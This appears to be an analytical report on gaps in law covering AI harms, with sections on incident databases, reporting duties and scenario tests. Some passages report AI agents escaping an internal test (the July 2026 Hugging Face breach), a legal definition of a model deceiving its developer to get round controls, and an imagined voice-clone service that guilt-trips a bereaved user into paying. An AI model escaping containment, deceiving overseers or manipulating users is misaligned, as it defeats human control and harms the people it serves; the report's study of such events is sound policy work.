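The man could easily apply at noon if he knew that it mattered. In a related area, Canadian constitutional law, the Supreme Court of Canada protects some characteristics that are not listed in the constitution but that a person could change only with unacceptable harm to their identity. Applying at noon would not harm his identity, and the constitutional right binds governments, not private employers.

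The main reply to Wachter is that indirect discrimination law can extend to many of these cases. It applies when a neutral-looking rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it. If the night-time applicants are mostly women who apply once their children are asleep, the rule may be indirect sex discrimination.

Two cases show how far discrimination law can reach. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), ethnic minority and older civil servants passed a promotion test at less than half the rate of their colleagues, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain the difference, which should help anyone challenging an opaque algorithm. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters six metres up in a mainly Roma district, where they were hard to read. The Court of Justice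 held that a shopkeeper who was not Roma could complain, because the practice disadvantaged her along with her neighbours.

Even so, the group the algorithm singles out must overlap with a protected one, and the claimant needs statistics to prove it. If people who apply at night are a random cross-section of the population, there is no claim. The reply also depends on governments continuing to support rules against unintentional discrimination. In April 2025 President Trump told American federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing such rules.

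The main argument for leaving the remaining groups unprotected is cost, since a duty to justify every correlation would fall on small firms as well as large ones. Every method of hiring disadvantages somebody, and employers have always rejected people for poor spelling or a dull covering letter. This argument is persuasive when one employer has an odd preference, because the applicant can apply elsewhere, but less so when one supplier's software shuts the same people out of most jobs in a town.

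### Digital imitations of the dead

In May 2025 an Arizona court played a video in which Christopher Pelkey, who had been killed in a road-rage shooting, appeared to forgive his killer. His sister had written the words and used AI to recreate his face and voice. Other imitations have upset the families of the people they depict. In autumn 2025 people used OpenAI's Sora app to make disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr., and the company blocked videos of him at his estate's request.

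Data protection law would be the most relevant law if the person were alive, because a face and a voice identify someone. The GDPR does not apply to dead people's data, but it allows member states to make their own rules for it.

**Italy** lets people exercise some of a dead person's data rights, including access, erasure and objection, if they have an interest of their own, are acting as the dead person's agent, or have family reasons that deserve protection. In 2021 a Milan court used this rule to order Apple to help the parents of a young chef killed in a road accident recover his photos and videos for a project in his memory. A daughter might similarly demand that a company erase the recordings behind a clone of her father's voice. But the rule is not specifically about replicas, and it could also help a son get the recordings to make such a clone.

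Under a **California** law in force since January 2025, anyone who uses a digital replica of a "deceased personality" in a film, video or sound recording without permission from the rights holders owes them at least $10,000. The protection lasts for 70 years after death, with exceptions for uses such as news, documentary and satire. It covers only people whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value when they died or gained it because of their death, which usually excludes people who were not well known.

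**Canada** has no equivalent law. British Columbia's Privacy Act lets people sue over unauthorised commercial use of their name or portrait, but that right ends when they die. In a 1996 case about a book on the pianist Glenn Gould, an Ontario judge suggested that a right to control the use of one's personality might pass to heirs, but rejected the estate's claim because the public had an interest in learning about Gould. The federal privacy statute restricts some disclosures for up to 20 years after a death, but gives relatives no clear right to complain about a replica.

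The strongest argument against regulating simulations of the dead is that families should decide for themselves how to grieve. In 2020 Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian, used a website called Project December to exchange messages with a simulation of his fiancée, who had died in 2012, and found it comforting. A law requiring the dead person's prior consent would have forbidden this, since she could hardly have considered the question. People may already publish a dead relative's letters or write an unkind biography, and in many countries nobody can sue for defaming the dead.

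Family choice does not help when relatives disagree, or when a company makes the replica without asking any of them. It is also a weak defence for a company that sells a widow a simulation of her husband and designs it to stop her from cancelling. But she is alive and can use whatever rules protect users of companion chatbots. The hardest case is an ordinary dead person whom a stranger imitates for fun. His children may be very distressed, but outside a few places such as Italy they will struggle to find a legal claim.

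### Small shifts in many people's opinions

A chatbot can also influence its users' political views. Hause Lin and colleagues measured this in *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (2025). About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, they recruited more than 2,300 people and randomly assigned each to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants rated their preference between the candidates on a 100-point scale before and after a short conversation.

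The chatbot arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, roughly four times the effect earlier studies had found for political advertisements. The one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points. These results show that one conversation can have a measurable effect, but they don't estimate the effect of an ordinary assistant with a slight political slant, because these chatbots had instructions to persuade and participants had agreed to discuss the election.

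If a chatbot used by ten million voters had such a slant and it changed the vote of one user in 500, it would change 20,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. None of those voters would know they had been affected, and no one could prove that a particular user would have voted differently without it. A complaint to a data protection regulator would also fail, because a slant that is the same for everyone does not depend on information about the user.

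The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to covering these harms because it does not require a victim. It makes online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections. However, an online platform is a service that spreads its users' information "to the public", and a chatbot's private reply goes to one person. A chatbot that searches the web might still count as a search engine. The EU's separate rules on political advertising cover messages by or for political actors and messages "designed to influence" a vote, which leaves out an accidental slant from training. The AI Act's ban on manipulation is also hard to apply because it requires significant harm.

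Free expression is the strongest reason not to regulate political slant in chatbots. Media outlets have always had political slants, and some have affected elections. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) compared American towns whose cable companies had added Fox News by 2000 with towns that did not yet have it, and estimated that the channel raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. Few people would want a government office to correct that, because whoever defined neutrality could impose their own politics, and the same danger would exist with chatbots.

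The comparison is weaker in one respect, because anyone can watch Fox News, but outsiders cannot read millions of private chatbot conversations, and a company can change its model overnight. Requiring companies to let independent researchers test their models for political slant would address this without dictating what opinions a chatbot expresses. It would give no individual a legal claim, but voters and journalists could at least find out about any slant.

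## Finding gaps by comparing incidents with court cases

Checking whether a particular law covers a particular harm finds only the gaps that someone thinks to look for. Researchers can also compare lists of AI incidents with court decisions. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or, on some lists, nearly did. Researchers sort the incidents and decisions by type of harm, then look for types that are common among the incidents but rare among the decisions. Victims of these harms may have no workable claim.

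Yu, Hutson and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for US federal courts in *Visible to the Court*. On 25 April 2026 they searched GovInfo, the government's public archive, and found 727 opinions (judges' written decisions) with the term "artificial intelligence" in the first ten pages. One of them read each opinion and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute, leaving 559 from 2006 to 2026.

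To sort the opinions, the team started from a list of AI policy problems by the legal scholar Ryan Calo and revised it over five rounds, reading ten random opinions in each. They ended with seven topics, and OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted the remaining opinions. Two people then checked a random 50 by hand. The team measured agreement with kappa, a score where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.86 for the topic of the dispute and 0.94 for the type of AI system and the parties. In a separate check of 70 opinions, on whether each party owned, used or was affected by the AI, it was 0.84.

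These scores are high, but a random sample of 50 opinions would include only about two discrimination cases, so the check gives little idea of how reliably GPT-5 recognised discrimination, the topic that matters most in the comparison.

The incidents came from the 16 March 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news reports. They had labels from a risk classification developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). One person matched those labels to the court topics by comparing their descriptions.

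### What the comparison found

| Type of incident | Share of incidents | Nearest court topic | Share of opinions (out of 469) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System safety, failures and limitations | 26.42% | None | n/a |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 19.53% | Split across several topics | n/a |
| Discrimination and unequal performance | 14.88% | Justice and equity | 4.69% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 8.50% | None | n/a |
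| Privacy and security | 7.69% | Data protection | 9.17% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 0.20% | Intellectual property | 28.79% |

Discrimination is the clearest mismatch, with 147 incidents but only 22 opinions. Yu and colleagues put its share of opinions at 4.69% in their comparison (22 of 469) but at 3.94% elsewhere (22 of all 559). They don't explain the smaller total, but judging by the counts, it leaves out 90 opinions on the use of AI in legal proceedings, which mostly concern people who filed court papers written with AI.

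Neither total is ideal, because those opinions are about conduct in court, not an injury that led someone to sue. Excluding all of them leaves 342 opinions, the total the team uses for its figures on the parties. Discrimination then makes up 6.4% of opinions, still less than half its share of incidents.

The lack of court topics for system failures and disinformation is weaker evidence of a gap, because the MIT labels describe harms and technologies while the court topics follow legal claims. A lawsuit over a system failure therefore appears under whatever claim the lawyer chose. In litigation over sexual assaults on Uber passengers, for example, the company's software had allegedly flagged a ride as high-risk, but nobody reassigned the driver or warned the passenger. Yu and colleagues file that case under harmful conduct. When somebody used AI to send robocalls in Joe Biden's voice, the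 League of Women Voters sued under a federal law on telephone calls, so the case counts as consumer protection rather than disinformation.

Intellectual property has the opposite mismatch, with 135 opinions and only two comparable incidents. Companies were the plaintiffs in 138 of the 342 opinions, and most of their cases concerned intellectual property. Which cases reach court therefore depends partly on who can afford to sue, and also on where a statute makes suing worthwhile. Many of the data protection cases rely on an Illinois law that lets people sue over the collection of their face scans or fingerprints. Someone in a state without such a law may have suffered the same harm but have no case to bring.

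### Why a mismatch is only a clue

A harm can be missing from the 559 opinions even though the law deals with it adequately, because many cases settle before a judge rules on anything. Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies produced an opinion only because the defendants asked the judge to dismiss it. If a family had settled before that stage, there would have been no opinion.

GovInfo also holds only federal opinions, while the coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco and the defamation case that Mark Walters lost in Georgia were filed in state court. The search would miss opinions that use "algorithm" or "automated decision system" instead of "artificial intelligence", or that first mention AI after page ten. Of the 44 opinions on generative AI, 25 date from 2025, but because lawsuits take years, most people harmed by a chatbot that year could not have had a ruling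 by April 2026.

Other explanations do point to a gap. Federal courts hear claims only from people who have themselves suffered a concrete injury, a requirement called standing, and many contracts send disputes to private arbitration. Yu and colleagues add that discrimination law often requires proof of intent, which is hard to find in an opaque system. Claims under the US Constitution do require that proof, but the main federal statute on employment discrimination also covers practices that disadvantage a group unintentionally. In *Mobley v Workday*, a judge has allowed a rejected job applicant to pursue that kind of claim against a maker of hiring software. The difficulty of proving intent therefore probably explains less of the shortfall than applicants' seldom learning that software rejected them.

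A large number of court opinions on a topic does not prove that the law works, because people could keep suing and losing. Yu and colleagues compared the number of opinions, not how many claimants won, and defendants often win early, for instance under Section 230.

### How incidents reach a list

The list of incidents has its own biases. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two best-known lists work.

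Volunteers send news articles, legal filings and other reports to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what to include. The database had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named people, and held 1,460 incidents. Yu and colleagues' percentages imply a total of about 988. Unclassified entries probably account for part of the difference, since Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that no classification covered the whole database.

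The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger list with much less human involvement. Software groups news articles about the same event, and language models decide whether each group describes an incident. The list had 9,218 entries, but many are duplicates, because articles about the same event can count as separate incidents if they appear more than four days apart. Mengesha and colleagues searched the list for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025 and found 77 matching entries, which came down to three separate cases after they removed duplicates and general articles.

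An event reaches either list only if someone notices the harm, recognises that AI played a part, records it and passes the record on to someone who reports it. The report must then reach the database and fit its definition. Sudden and dramatic events that happen to articulate English speakers usually meet these conditions. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that would not, because it penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English.

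Some harms appear in neither the incident reports nor the court cases, so comparing the two won't reveal a gap. For example, a man whom twenty-one employers reject for applying after midnight doesn't know why they rejected him, so he will neither sue nor call a journalist.

A count of incidents also cannot show whether a technology is becoming more dangerous. The AI Incident Database had two entries for 2024 about chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and 12 for 2025. Using OpenAI's published figures and assuming that other companies' chatbots behaved similarly, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that American users sought help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that chatbots responded badly in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, so the number of bad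 responses rose while their share fell from about 60% to a third. The estimates are rough, but they suggest that the database holds a tiny fraction of the cases and that its entries grew much faster than the number of bad responses.

### One event under several definitions

What counts as an incident also varies, which matters for events like the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped an internal test but nobody was physically hurt.

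| Definition | What it requires | Does the Hugging Face breach count? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated | Yes |
| OECD | Actual harm of a listed kind, such as harm to health, property or rights | Probably, as harm to property |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A "serious incident" involving a high-risk system | No, because the agents were not a high-risk system |
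| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving one of the most powerful models | Probably not |

If OpenAI had stopped the agents as they were leaving the test environment, the AI Incident Database could still have counted the event as a near harm, but the OECD would have classed it as a "hazard" rather than an incident.

California's definition covers four kinds of event, three of which require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round its controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The breach would count only if the agents had also deceived their developer in this way. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, use the case to argue for stronger duties to share information.

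The EU has a separate reporting rule for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act covered this incident but may not cover future ones. One reason for doubt is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model's release. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how it applies when a model escapes a test meant to be contained.

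### Who has to report an incident

If companies had to report incidents, the lists would depend less on what journalists happen to notice. The main duties are narrow, however:

| Law | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" |
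| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developers of the most powerful models | 72 hours, according to Foxxe Labs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark* |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus sends some of these reports to the AI Office instead. The duty will have little practical effect until the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027. New York has adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident.

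None of these laws would clearly have required Character Technologies to report the death of Sewell Setzer. A companion chatbot is not normally a high-risk system under EU law, and the death of one user is far below the scale of a catastrophic risk under California or New York law. The reporting rules therefore miss mostly the same harms as the general AI laws that contain them.

Article 73 could eventually help with discrimination, because a serious incident includes a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. But under the Commission's draft guidance, only significant interference with rights on a large scale is reportable, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. Recruitment software that discriminates against a whole group could qualify, unlike a single unfair rejection, but the provider would first have to notice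 the pattern. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticises the draft for concentrating on single systems and single failures, when serious harm can also build up as several systems interact.

Most other places have less. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that as of July 2025 only China and the EU had made reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, then examined twenty jurisdictions that don't host a developer of the most advanced models, including the EU, the UK, Canada, Brazil, India and Japan. In their view, a reporting duty is enforceable only if it has four parts:

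- a body that receives the report
- an event that triggers the duty
- a deadline
- a consequence for failing to report.

Of the 27 provisions found to require or recommend some form of reporting, only three set both a deadline and a consequence. These are Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the Omnibus provision that redirects some Article 73 reports, and a Brazilian rule that applies only to the courts' own use of generative AI. Article 55 of the EU AI Act is not among them because it requires reporting "without undue delay" rather than by a fixed deadline, although a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the companies that sign it.

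Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. Two of these, France and Germany, rely on EU law, and the other eight, including Canada, have no duty at all. Schwab and colleagues counted only rules that cover general-purpose AI, so a company may still have to report a data breach or a dangerous product under older laws. But those laws apply only to specific kinds of events. For example, a data breach rule would not cover an AI system that harms someone without leaking personal data, however serious the harm.

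Better reporting would not automatically improve the public lists, because authorities can keep the reports private. Mengesha and colleagues point out that EU authorities have no duty to combine or publish the reports, and that the California and New York laws do not require public disclosure. Schwab and colleagues found no body responsible for combining reports from different companies in any of the twenty jurisdictions. If five companies' chatbots each gave the same dangerous medical advice once, nobody would be responsible for noticing the pattern.

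### What happens before anyone is hurt

Aviation and other high-risk industries collect reports of near misses to fix dangers before they kill someone. Sidhu and colleagues found no comparable, widely used system for AI, and Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report a near miss in any of the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Courts don't fill this gap, because a negligence claim requires actual damage. If an agent almost deletes a hospital's records, nobody has grounds to sue for negligence.

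Companies may know of many more incidents than the public does. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had and where the EU was affected (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

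Even complete records would not cover a product that nobody has released yet, or a harm too rare to have happened. An empty category could mean that a danger is well controlled or that it is new. Reading the law can also reveal a gap before records accumulate. Dunn found the gap in Canada's intimate-image offence in 2024 by reading the definition, a year before a judge acquitted the man in Burlington.

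## Testing scenarios against the law before harm occurs

Dunn tried out Canada's definition on invented examples. Lawyers can do this more systematically by writing a short, realistic story in which an AI system harms someone, then checking whether any legal rule would have prevented the harm or would compensate the victim. A scenario test doesn't need a lawsuit or a news report, so it can cover products that are new or not yet on sale.

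### AWO's 2023 analysis

The law firm AWO has carried out two scenario tests for the Ada Lovelace Institute. The Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) summarises the earlier one, which followed the white paper that left AI to existing regulators. AWO asked five legal questions about each of three uses of AI that could cause unintended harm: software that manages workplace shifts, a system that analyses biometric data for a mortgage application, and a government chatbot that advises people claiming benefits.

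| | Shift software | Mortgage system | Benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law impose requirements in advance? | Limited | Medium | Low |
| Would a regulator probably prevent the harm? | Unlikely | Medium | Very unlikely |
| Could the person find out about the harm and prove it? | Low to medium | Poor | Poor |
| Is there a legal right to redress? | Medium | Good | Medium |
| Can people enforce that right in practice? | Impractical | Practical | Practical |

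The mortgage applicant is the best protected because finance has a regulator with strong powers and an ombudsman who settles complaints for free. But she would find it very hard to discover that the biometric analysis had harmed her, so she might never use either. The shift worker has some rights under data protection, equality and employment law, but would have to go to a court or tribunal to enforce them. Those rights also do not cover worse working conditions in general.

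AWO thought it unrealistic to expect the UK's data protection and equality regulators to protect people reliably from AI harms across the whole economy, because these regulators lack the powers, money and information and have not always used the powers they have. AWO solicitor Alex Lawrence-Archer, quoted in Computer Weekly's *‘Significant gaps’ in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, said people need both rights and "realistic avenues" for enforcing them.

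AWO assumed that Parliament would pass a data protection bill it was considering at the time. The bill died when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election, so the ratings are based on rules that never took effect in quite that form.

### Four invented assistants

The Institute published AWO's second analysis, which examines "Advanced AI Assistants" under the law of England and Wales, on 1 December 2025. Wiggin's *Advanced AI Assistants* describes these as apps built on foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) that converse fluently, adapt to each user and play human-like roles. Institute researcher Julia Smakman describes the scenarios in *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (2025). The Institute's staff wanted them to be realistic and important, either because the users were vulnerable or because the effects could spread through society.

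| Assistant | What goes wrong | Harms |
|---|---|---|
| Mental wellbeing assistant | It seems caring but misses signs that a user is getting worse and does not refer the user to a professional | Psychological harm, dependency, social withdrawal |
| Personal assistant | It manages a user's purchases and investments but makes choices that are not in the user's interest | Financial loss, less control over spending |
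| Legal advice assistant | A legal centre's clients use it to draft replies about housing or benefits, and its advice is wrong | Lost income or benefits |
| AI companion | It gradually reinforces one ideology until the user's views become more intolerant | Political manipulation, distorted opinions |

AWO considered general laws on data protection, consumer protection, contract and human rights, and sector-specific rules, such as those for financial services and the legal professions. These laws covered all four scenarios poorly, and Smakman writes that it was difficult to find any effective route to redress. Where a law did apply, it fit the scenario poorly and often gave little protection in practice. MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025) reports the conclusion that people and businesses have "no meaningful protection" from these harms.

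The obstacles differ between the scenarios. The wellbeing assistant is a medical device under UK rules only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, so selling it as emotional support probably keeps it outside those rules. The EU's risk tiers have the same weakness because they also depend on the maker's stated purpose. The user of the personal assistant has lost money but suffered no physical injury, and negligence law rarely compensates purely financial loss. The legal status of the assistant's "decisions" is also unclear.

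The client of the legal centre is probably in the best position, because the centre owes its clients a duty of care whatever tools it uses. Someone who uses a similar assistant at home has no centre to sue. *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services*, published by the Legal Services Board, supports the Institute's pessimism here. The Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales, found almost no standards written for consumer AI legal tools. Of the standards that exist, 58% are non-binding guidance that cannot be enforced, and protection is weak on complaints and redress.

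The AI companion's user has the weakest position because he has no loss he could quantify and probably thinks he changed his mind on his own.

### Six reasons for the poor coverage

Smakman gives six reasons why the law covered the scenarios so badly:

1. The UK has no statute aimed at AI, let alone at assistants, so protection comes piecemeal from general laws and the rules of particular sectors.
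2. Stronger rules tend to be all or nothing. They apply in full above some threshold, such as the definition of a medical device, and not at all below it.
3. Users struggle to get evidence. Data protection law entitles them to general information about how a company handles their data, but not to an account of how the assistant behaved in their case.
4. Claimants often have to prove that the developer fell below a standard of care, and nobody has settled what that standard is. A developer that failed to stop its legal assistant from inventing law may or may not have been careless.
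5. Individual claims rely on users to notice problems, but assistants encourage users to trust them. A user who trusted one too much may also have failed to take chances to limit the loss, which can weaken a claim.
6. Some of the harms, such as emotional harm and influence over opinions, do not fit existing legal categories.

The point about evidence is slightly overstated. Data protection law also lets people obtain a copy of their own personal data, which should normally include their conversations with the assistant. This right does not give them access to the company's testing records or its reasons for designing the assistant as it did.

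Four scenarios also cannot show how much of the law is defective. The Institute chose them because they were serious and plausible, not at random, so four poor results out of four do not mean that most harms from assistants lack a remedy. The Institute was also not neutral. It had called for stronger AI regulation for years, and in July 2026 it proposed a dedicated regulator with powers to compel access to models and set conditions for their release (MLex, 2026).

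*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, takes a different approach and reaches a similar view. It draws on more than 70 written submissions and ten sessions with witnesses, and calls the law "patchy and confused". The committee was particularly concerned that powerful developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to prevent harm.

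A group of senior English lawyers was more confident in existing law. Lavy, Munden and colleagues wrote *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes statements on law and technology. The paper sets out how private law deals with AI harm that nobody intended. They think English law already has the tools it needs, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*. They accept that an AI system cannot be liable and that a claimant generally must prove fault, except in some product liability cases.

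The Taskforce also worked with examples. Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts* says these could help judges, although the statement does not bind them. The Taskforce and the Institute disagree largely because the Taskforce asked how private law would assign liability, while the Institute asked whether an ordinary user would get any redress in practice. A law can assign liability for a harm and still leave the user without redress if a claim costs more than the user has lost.

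Since December 2025, Parliament has given ministers powers to amend the Online Safety Act, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*. In June 2026 the government announced a ban on "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). The ban would do little for an adult in any of the four scenarios.

### Similar exercises elsewhere

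Goutbeek's paper on AI companions does much the same for a single product in the EU. It explains why existing rules are insufficient and makes three proposals for the Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU consumer law. In Virginia, the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) followed a 2025 report on chatbots with *AI Chatbots* (2026), a supplement on companionship and minors that deals with emotional and relational harms.

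Canadian work has mostly started from past events, such as the Tumbler Ridge shooting and the Grok images. Dunn's comparison of federal and provincial definitions is the closest Canadian equivalent to the British tests, but it covers only one kind of harm.

### Searching statutes with language models

A scenario test depends on finding every law that might apply, which is slow work. The United States Code alone runs to more than 32 million words. Language models can read it quickly, but a claim that no law covers a harm is wrong if the search missed even one that does. The most important measure of a search tool is therefore its recall, the share of relevant provisions it finds. Precision, the share of its findings that are relevant, matters less because a lawyer can discard the irrelevant ones.

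For *What Is the Law?* (2025), Surani and colleagues at Stanford University built STARA, a system that gives a language model the structure and context of each statute. They tested STARA and three commercial tools by asking each to list the federal laws that create crimes.

| System | Provisions found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARA | 1,983 | 98% | 99.8% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 282 | 89% | 14.4% |
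| OpenAI Deep Research | 84 | 88.1% | 4.4% |
| Westlaw AI Jurisdictional Survey | 113 | 41.5% | 7.2% |

Gemini Deep Research missed about six in seven of these crimes. Nearly everything it listed was correct, so a lawyer who checked only its list would have thought the answer reliable.

Finding a provision is easier than reading it accurately. Surani and colleagues scored how accurately and completely their system identified each offence and its penalties, and a basic version got 28% while the finished one got 76%. The coverage test depends on these details, since a single word such as "recording" can decide whether an offence covers an image.

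Hariri and Ho's *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) tested language models on a harder task, answering questions about unemployment insurance law in the American states. The models had a search tool for retrieving the relevant text, but even the best one scored below 70% on a measure that combines precision and recall. Hariri and Ho concluded that models help with preliminary research but fall far short of claims that they can do the whole job.

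These results are from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so current ones would probably score higher. Both tests measure how well software finds existing laws, not whether it can also recognize that a harm fits none of them.

People have already used such surveys, though often to cut law instead of adding to it. RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes how San Francisco's City Attorney used STARA to list the reports that city law requires, which led to a proposal to abolish or amend 36% of them. Goutbeek used AI tools more narrowly, to look for sources that might contradict his argument about AI companions, and then checked the factual claims himself. A team running a scenario test could similarly ask a model to look for a law that already covers each supposed gap.

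### A procedure that others can repeat

The two AWO studies suggest a method that any group of lawyers could follow:

1. **Fix the place and the date.** The answer may change with the next amendment, as it did in Canada on 18 July 2026.
2. **Draw the harms from a taxonomy.** A list of types of harm stops the team from testing only what is in the news. The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2023 report divides AI harms into accidents, deliberate misuse, structural harms such as changes to jobs or democracy, and upstream harms such as poor labour practices in building the systems. The team can then list specific harms under each.
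3. **Vary the actor, the victim and the severity.** The actor might be a company, a private individual, an agent acting without instructions or somebody anonymous. The victim might be a customer, a bystander, a group or a dead person's family.
4. **Put the coverage test's six questions to each law.** The list should include older laws on subjects like contracts, consumer sales and telephone calls.
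5. **Record every answer, with the section or case that supports it.** "Unknown" is a proper answer.
6. **Note whether an ordinary person could afford to use the law,** as AWO did in 2023.
7. **Have a second team repeat the exercise** without seeing the first team's results.

Changing one fact of a scenario at a time shows which element the outcome depends on. In Canada, changing the victim's age from 17 to 18 would have pointed to the gap in the intimate-image offence before the two acquittals.

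Recording every "no", not only the first, is also useful because a legislature that fixes only the first problem may still leave the victim without a remedy.

Twenty harms, four actors, four victims and three levels of severity make 960 scenarios, too many to manage. A team could discard the nonsensical ones, pick 40 of the rest at random, and add others it considers especially serious. Unlike the Ada Lovelace Institute's selection, the random sample would allow a rough estimate of how common gaps are. If 10 of the 40 were gaps, the true share among all the sensible scenarios would probably lie between 14% and 40%.

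### A dead father's voice

Suppose that in late 2027 a retired bus driver dies in Ireland, leaving two adult daughters. The elder uploads his voicemails to a paid service that imitates his voice and answers her calls. The service tells her at the start that she is talking to AI. Whenever she tries to cancel, the voice says it can't bear to lose her again, and it urges her to buy subscriptions for her children. She spends €1,800 in a year and is miserable, but no doctor diagnoses an illness. Her younger sister, who has never used the service, is distraught that a company is selling their father's voice and wants it to stop.

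The table shows the elder daughter's position. It omits the question about a duty to act, because her complaint concerns what the company did.

| Rule | Scope | Wording | Actor | Injury | Entitled person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, ban on manipulation | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Unknown: the harm must be significant | Yes, but only to complain |
| AI Act, duty to disclose AI | Yes | No: the company disclosed it | Yes | Not needed | Yes, but only to complain |
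| GDPR, for the father's voice | Yes | No: he is dead | Yes | Unknown | No |
| EU product liability | Yes | Unknown: a sales pitch may not be a defect | Yes | No: she has no medically recognised injury | Yes |
| Negligence | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: she has no psychiatric illness, and has only lost money | Yes |
| Consumer law on aggressive selling | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes: she has lost money | Yes |

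Most of these answers, except the one on consumer law, follow from the earlier discussion of each law. Irish courts, like English ones, require a recognisable psychiatric illness in negligence cases. EU consumer law bans aggressive selling, one sign of which is a trader knowingly exploiting a misfortune serious enough to impair the customer's judgement. A company whose customers are all bereaved could hardly deny knowing about the misfortune. Ireland's Consumer Protection Act 2007 lets a consumer claim damages for such practices, and the sum is small enough that she might not need a lawyer. She therefore has a realistic remedy, so her case does not fall into a gap between the laws.

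Her sister's case probably falls between these laws. She bought nothing, so the rule on aggressive selling does not help her. She is distressed but not ill, so she has no claim in negligence or product liability. The GDPR lets her demand that the company erase any data it holds about her, perhaps because her sister mentioned her in a call, but not their father's voice.

The result would change in Italy, where the rule on dead people's data would probably help the younger daughter. If the family lived in California and the father had been a famous singer, the rule on digital replicas might apply, but the elder daughter's permission could complicate a claim.

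The law that applies also depends on who built the imitation. If the elder daughter had built it at home with free software, no trader would be involved, and the AI Act's exemption for personal use would cover her. The younger daughter's dispute would then be with her sister, and she would still have no clear legal claim.

### Estimating what both teams missed

The second team checks the first team's answers, and its results also give an estimate of how many gaps both teams missed. Biologists use the same method, capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch, mark and release some fish, then later catch another batch. If the second batch includes half of the marked fish, it probably contains about half of all the fish in the lake.

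Suppose the first team finds 12 gaps and the second finds 10, of which 6 are the same. The second team found 6 of the first team's 12 gaps, or half. If it was equally good at finding the gaps that the first team missed, its 10 gaps are half of the total, which must be about 20:

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Between them the teams found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different gaps, so about 4 remain unseen.

With such small numbers, the estimate is very uncertain. A common correction for small samples adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end, giving 13 × 11 / 7 − 1, or about 19.4. The usual margin of error extends up to about 25, so the teams may have found everything or missed as many as nine.

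The method rests on several assumptions:

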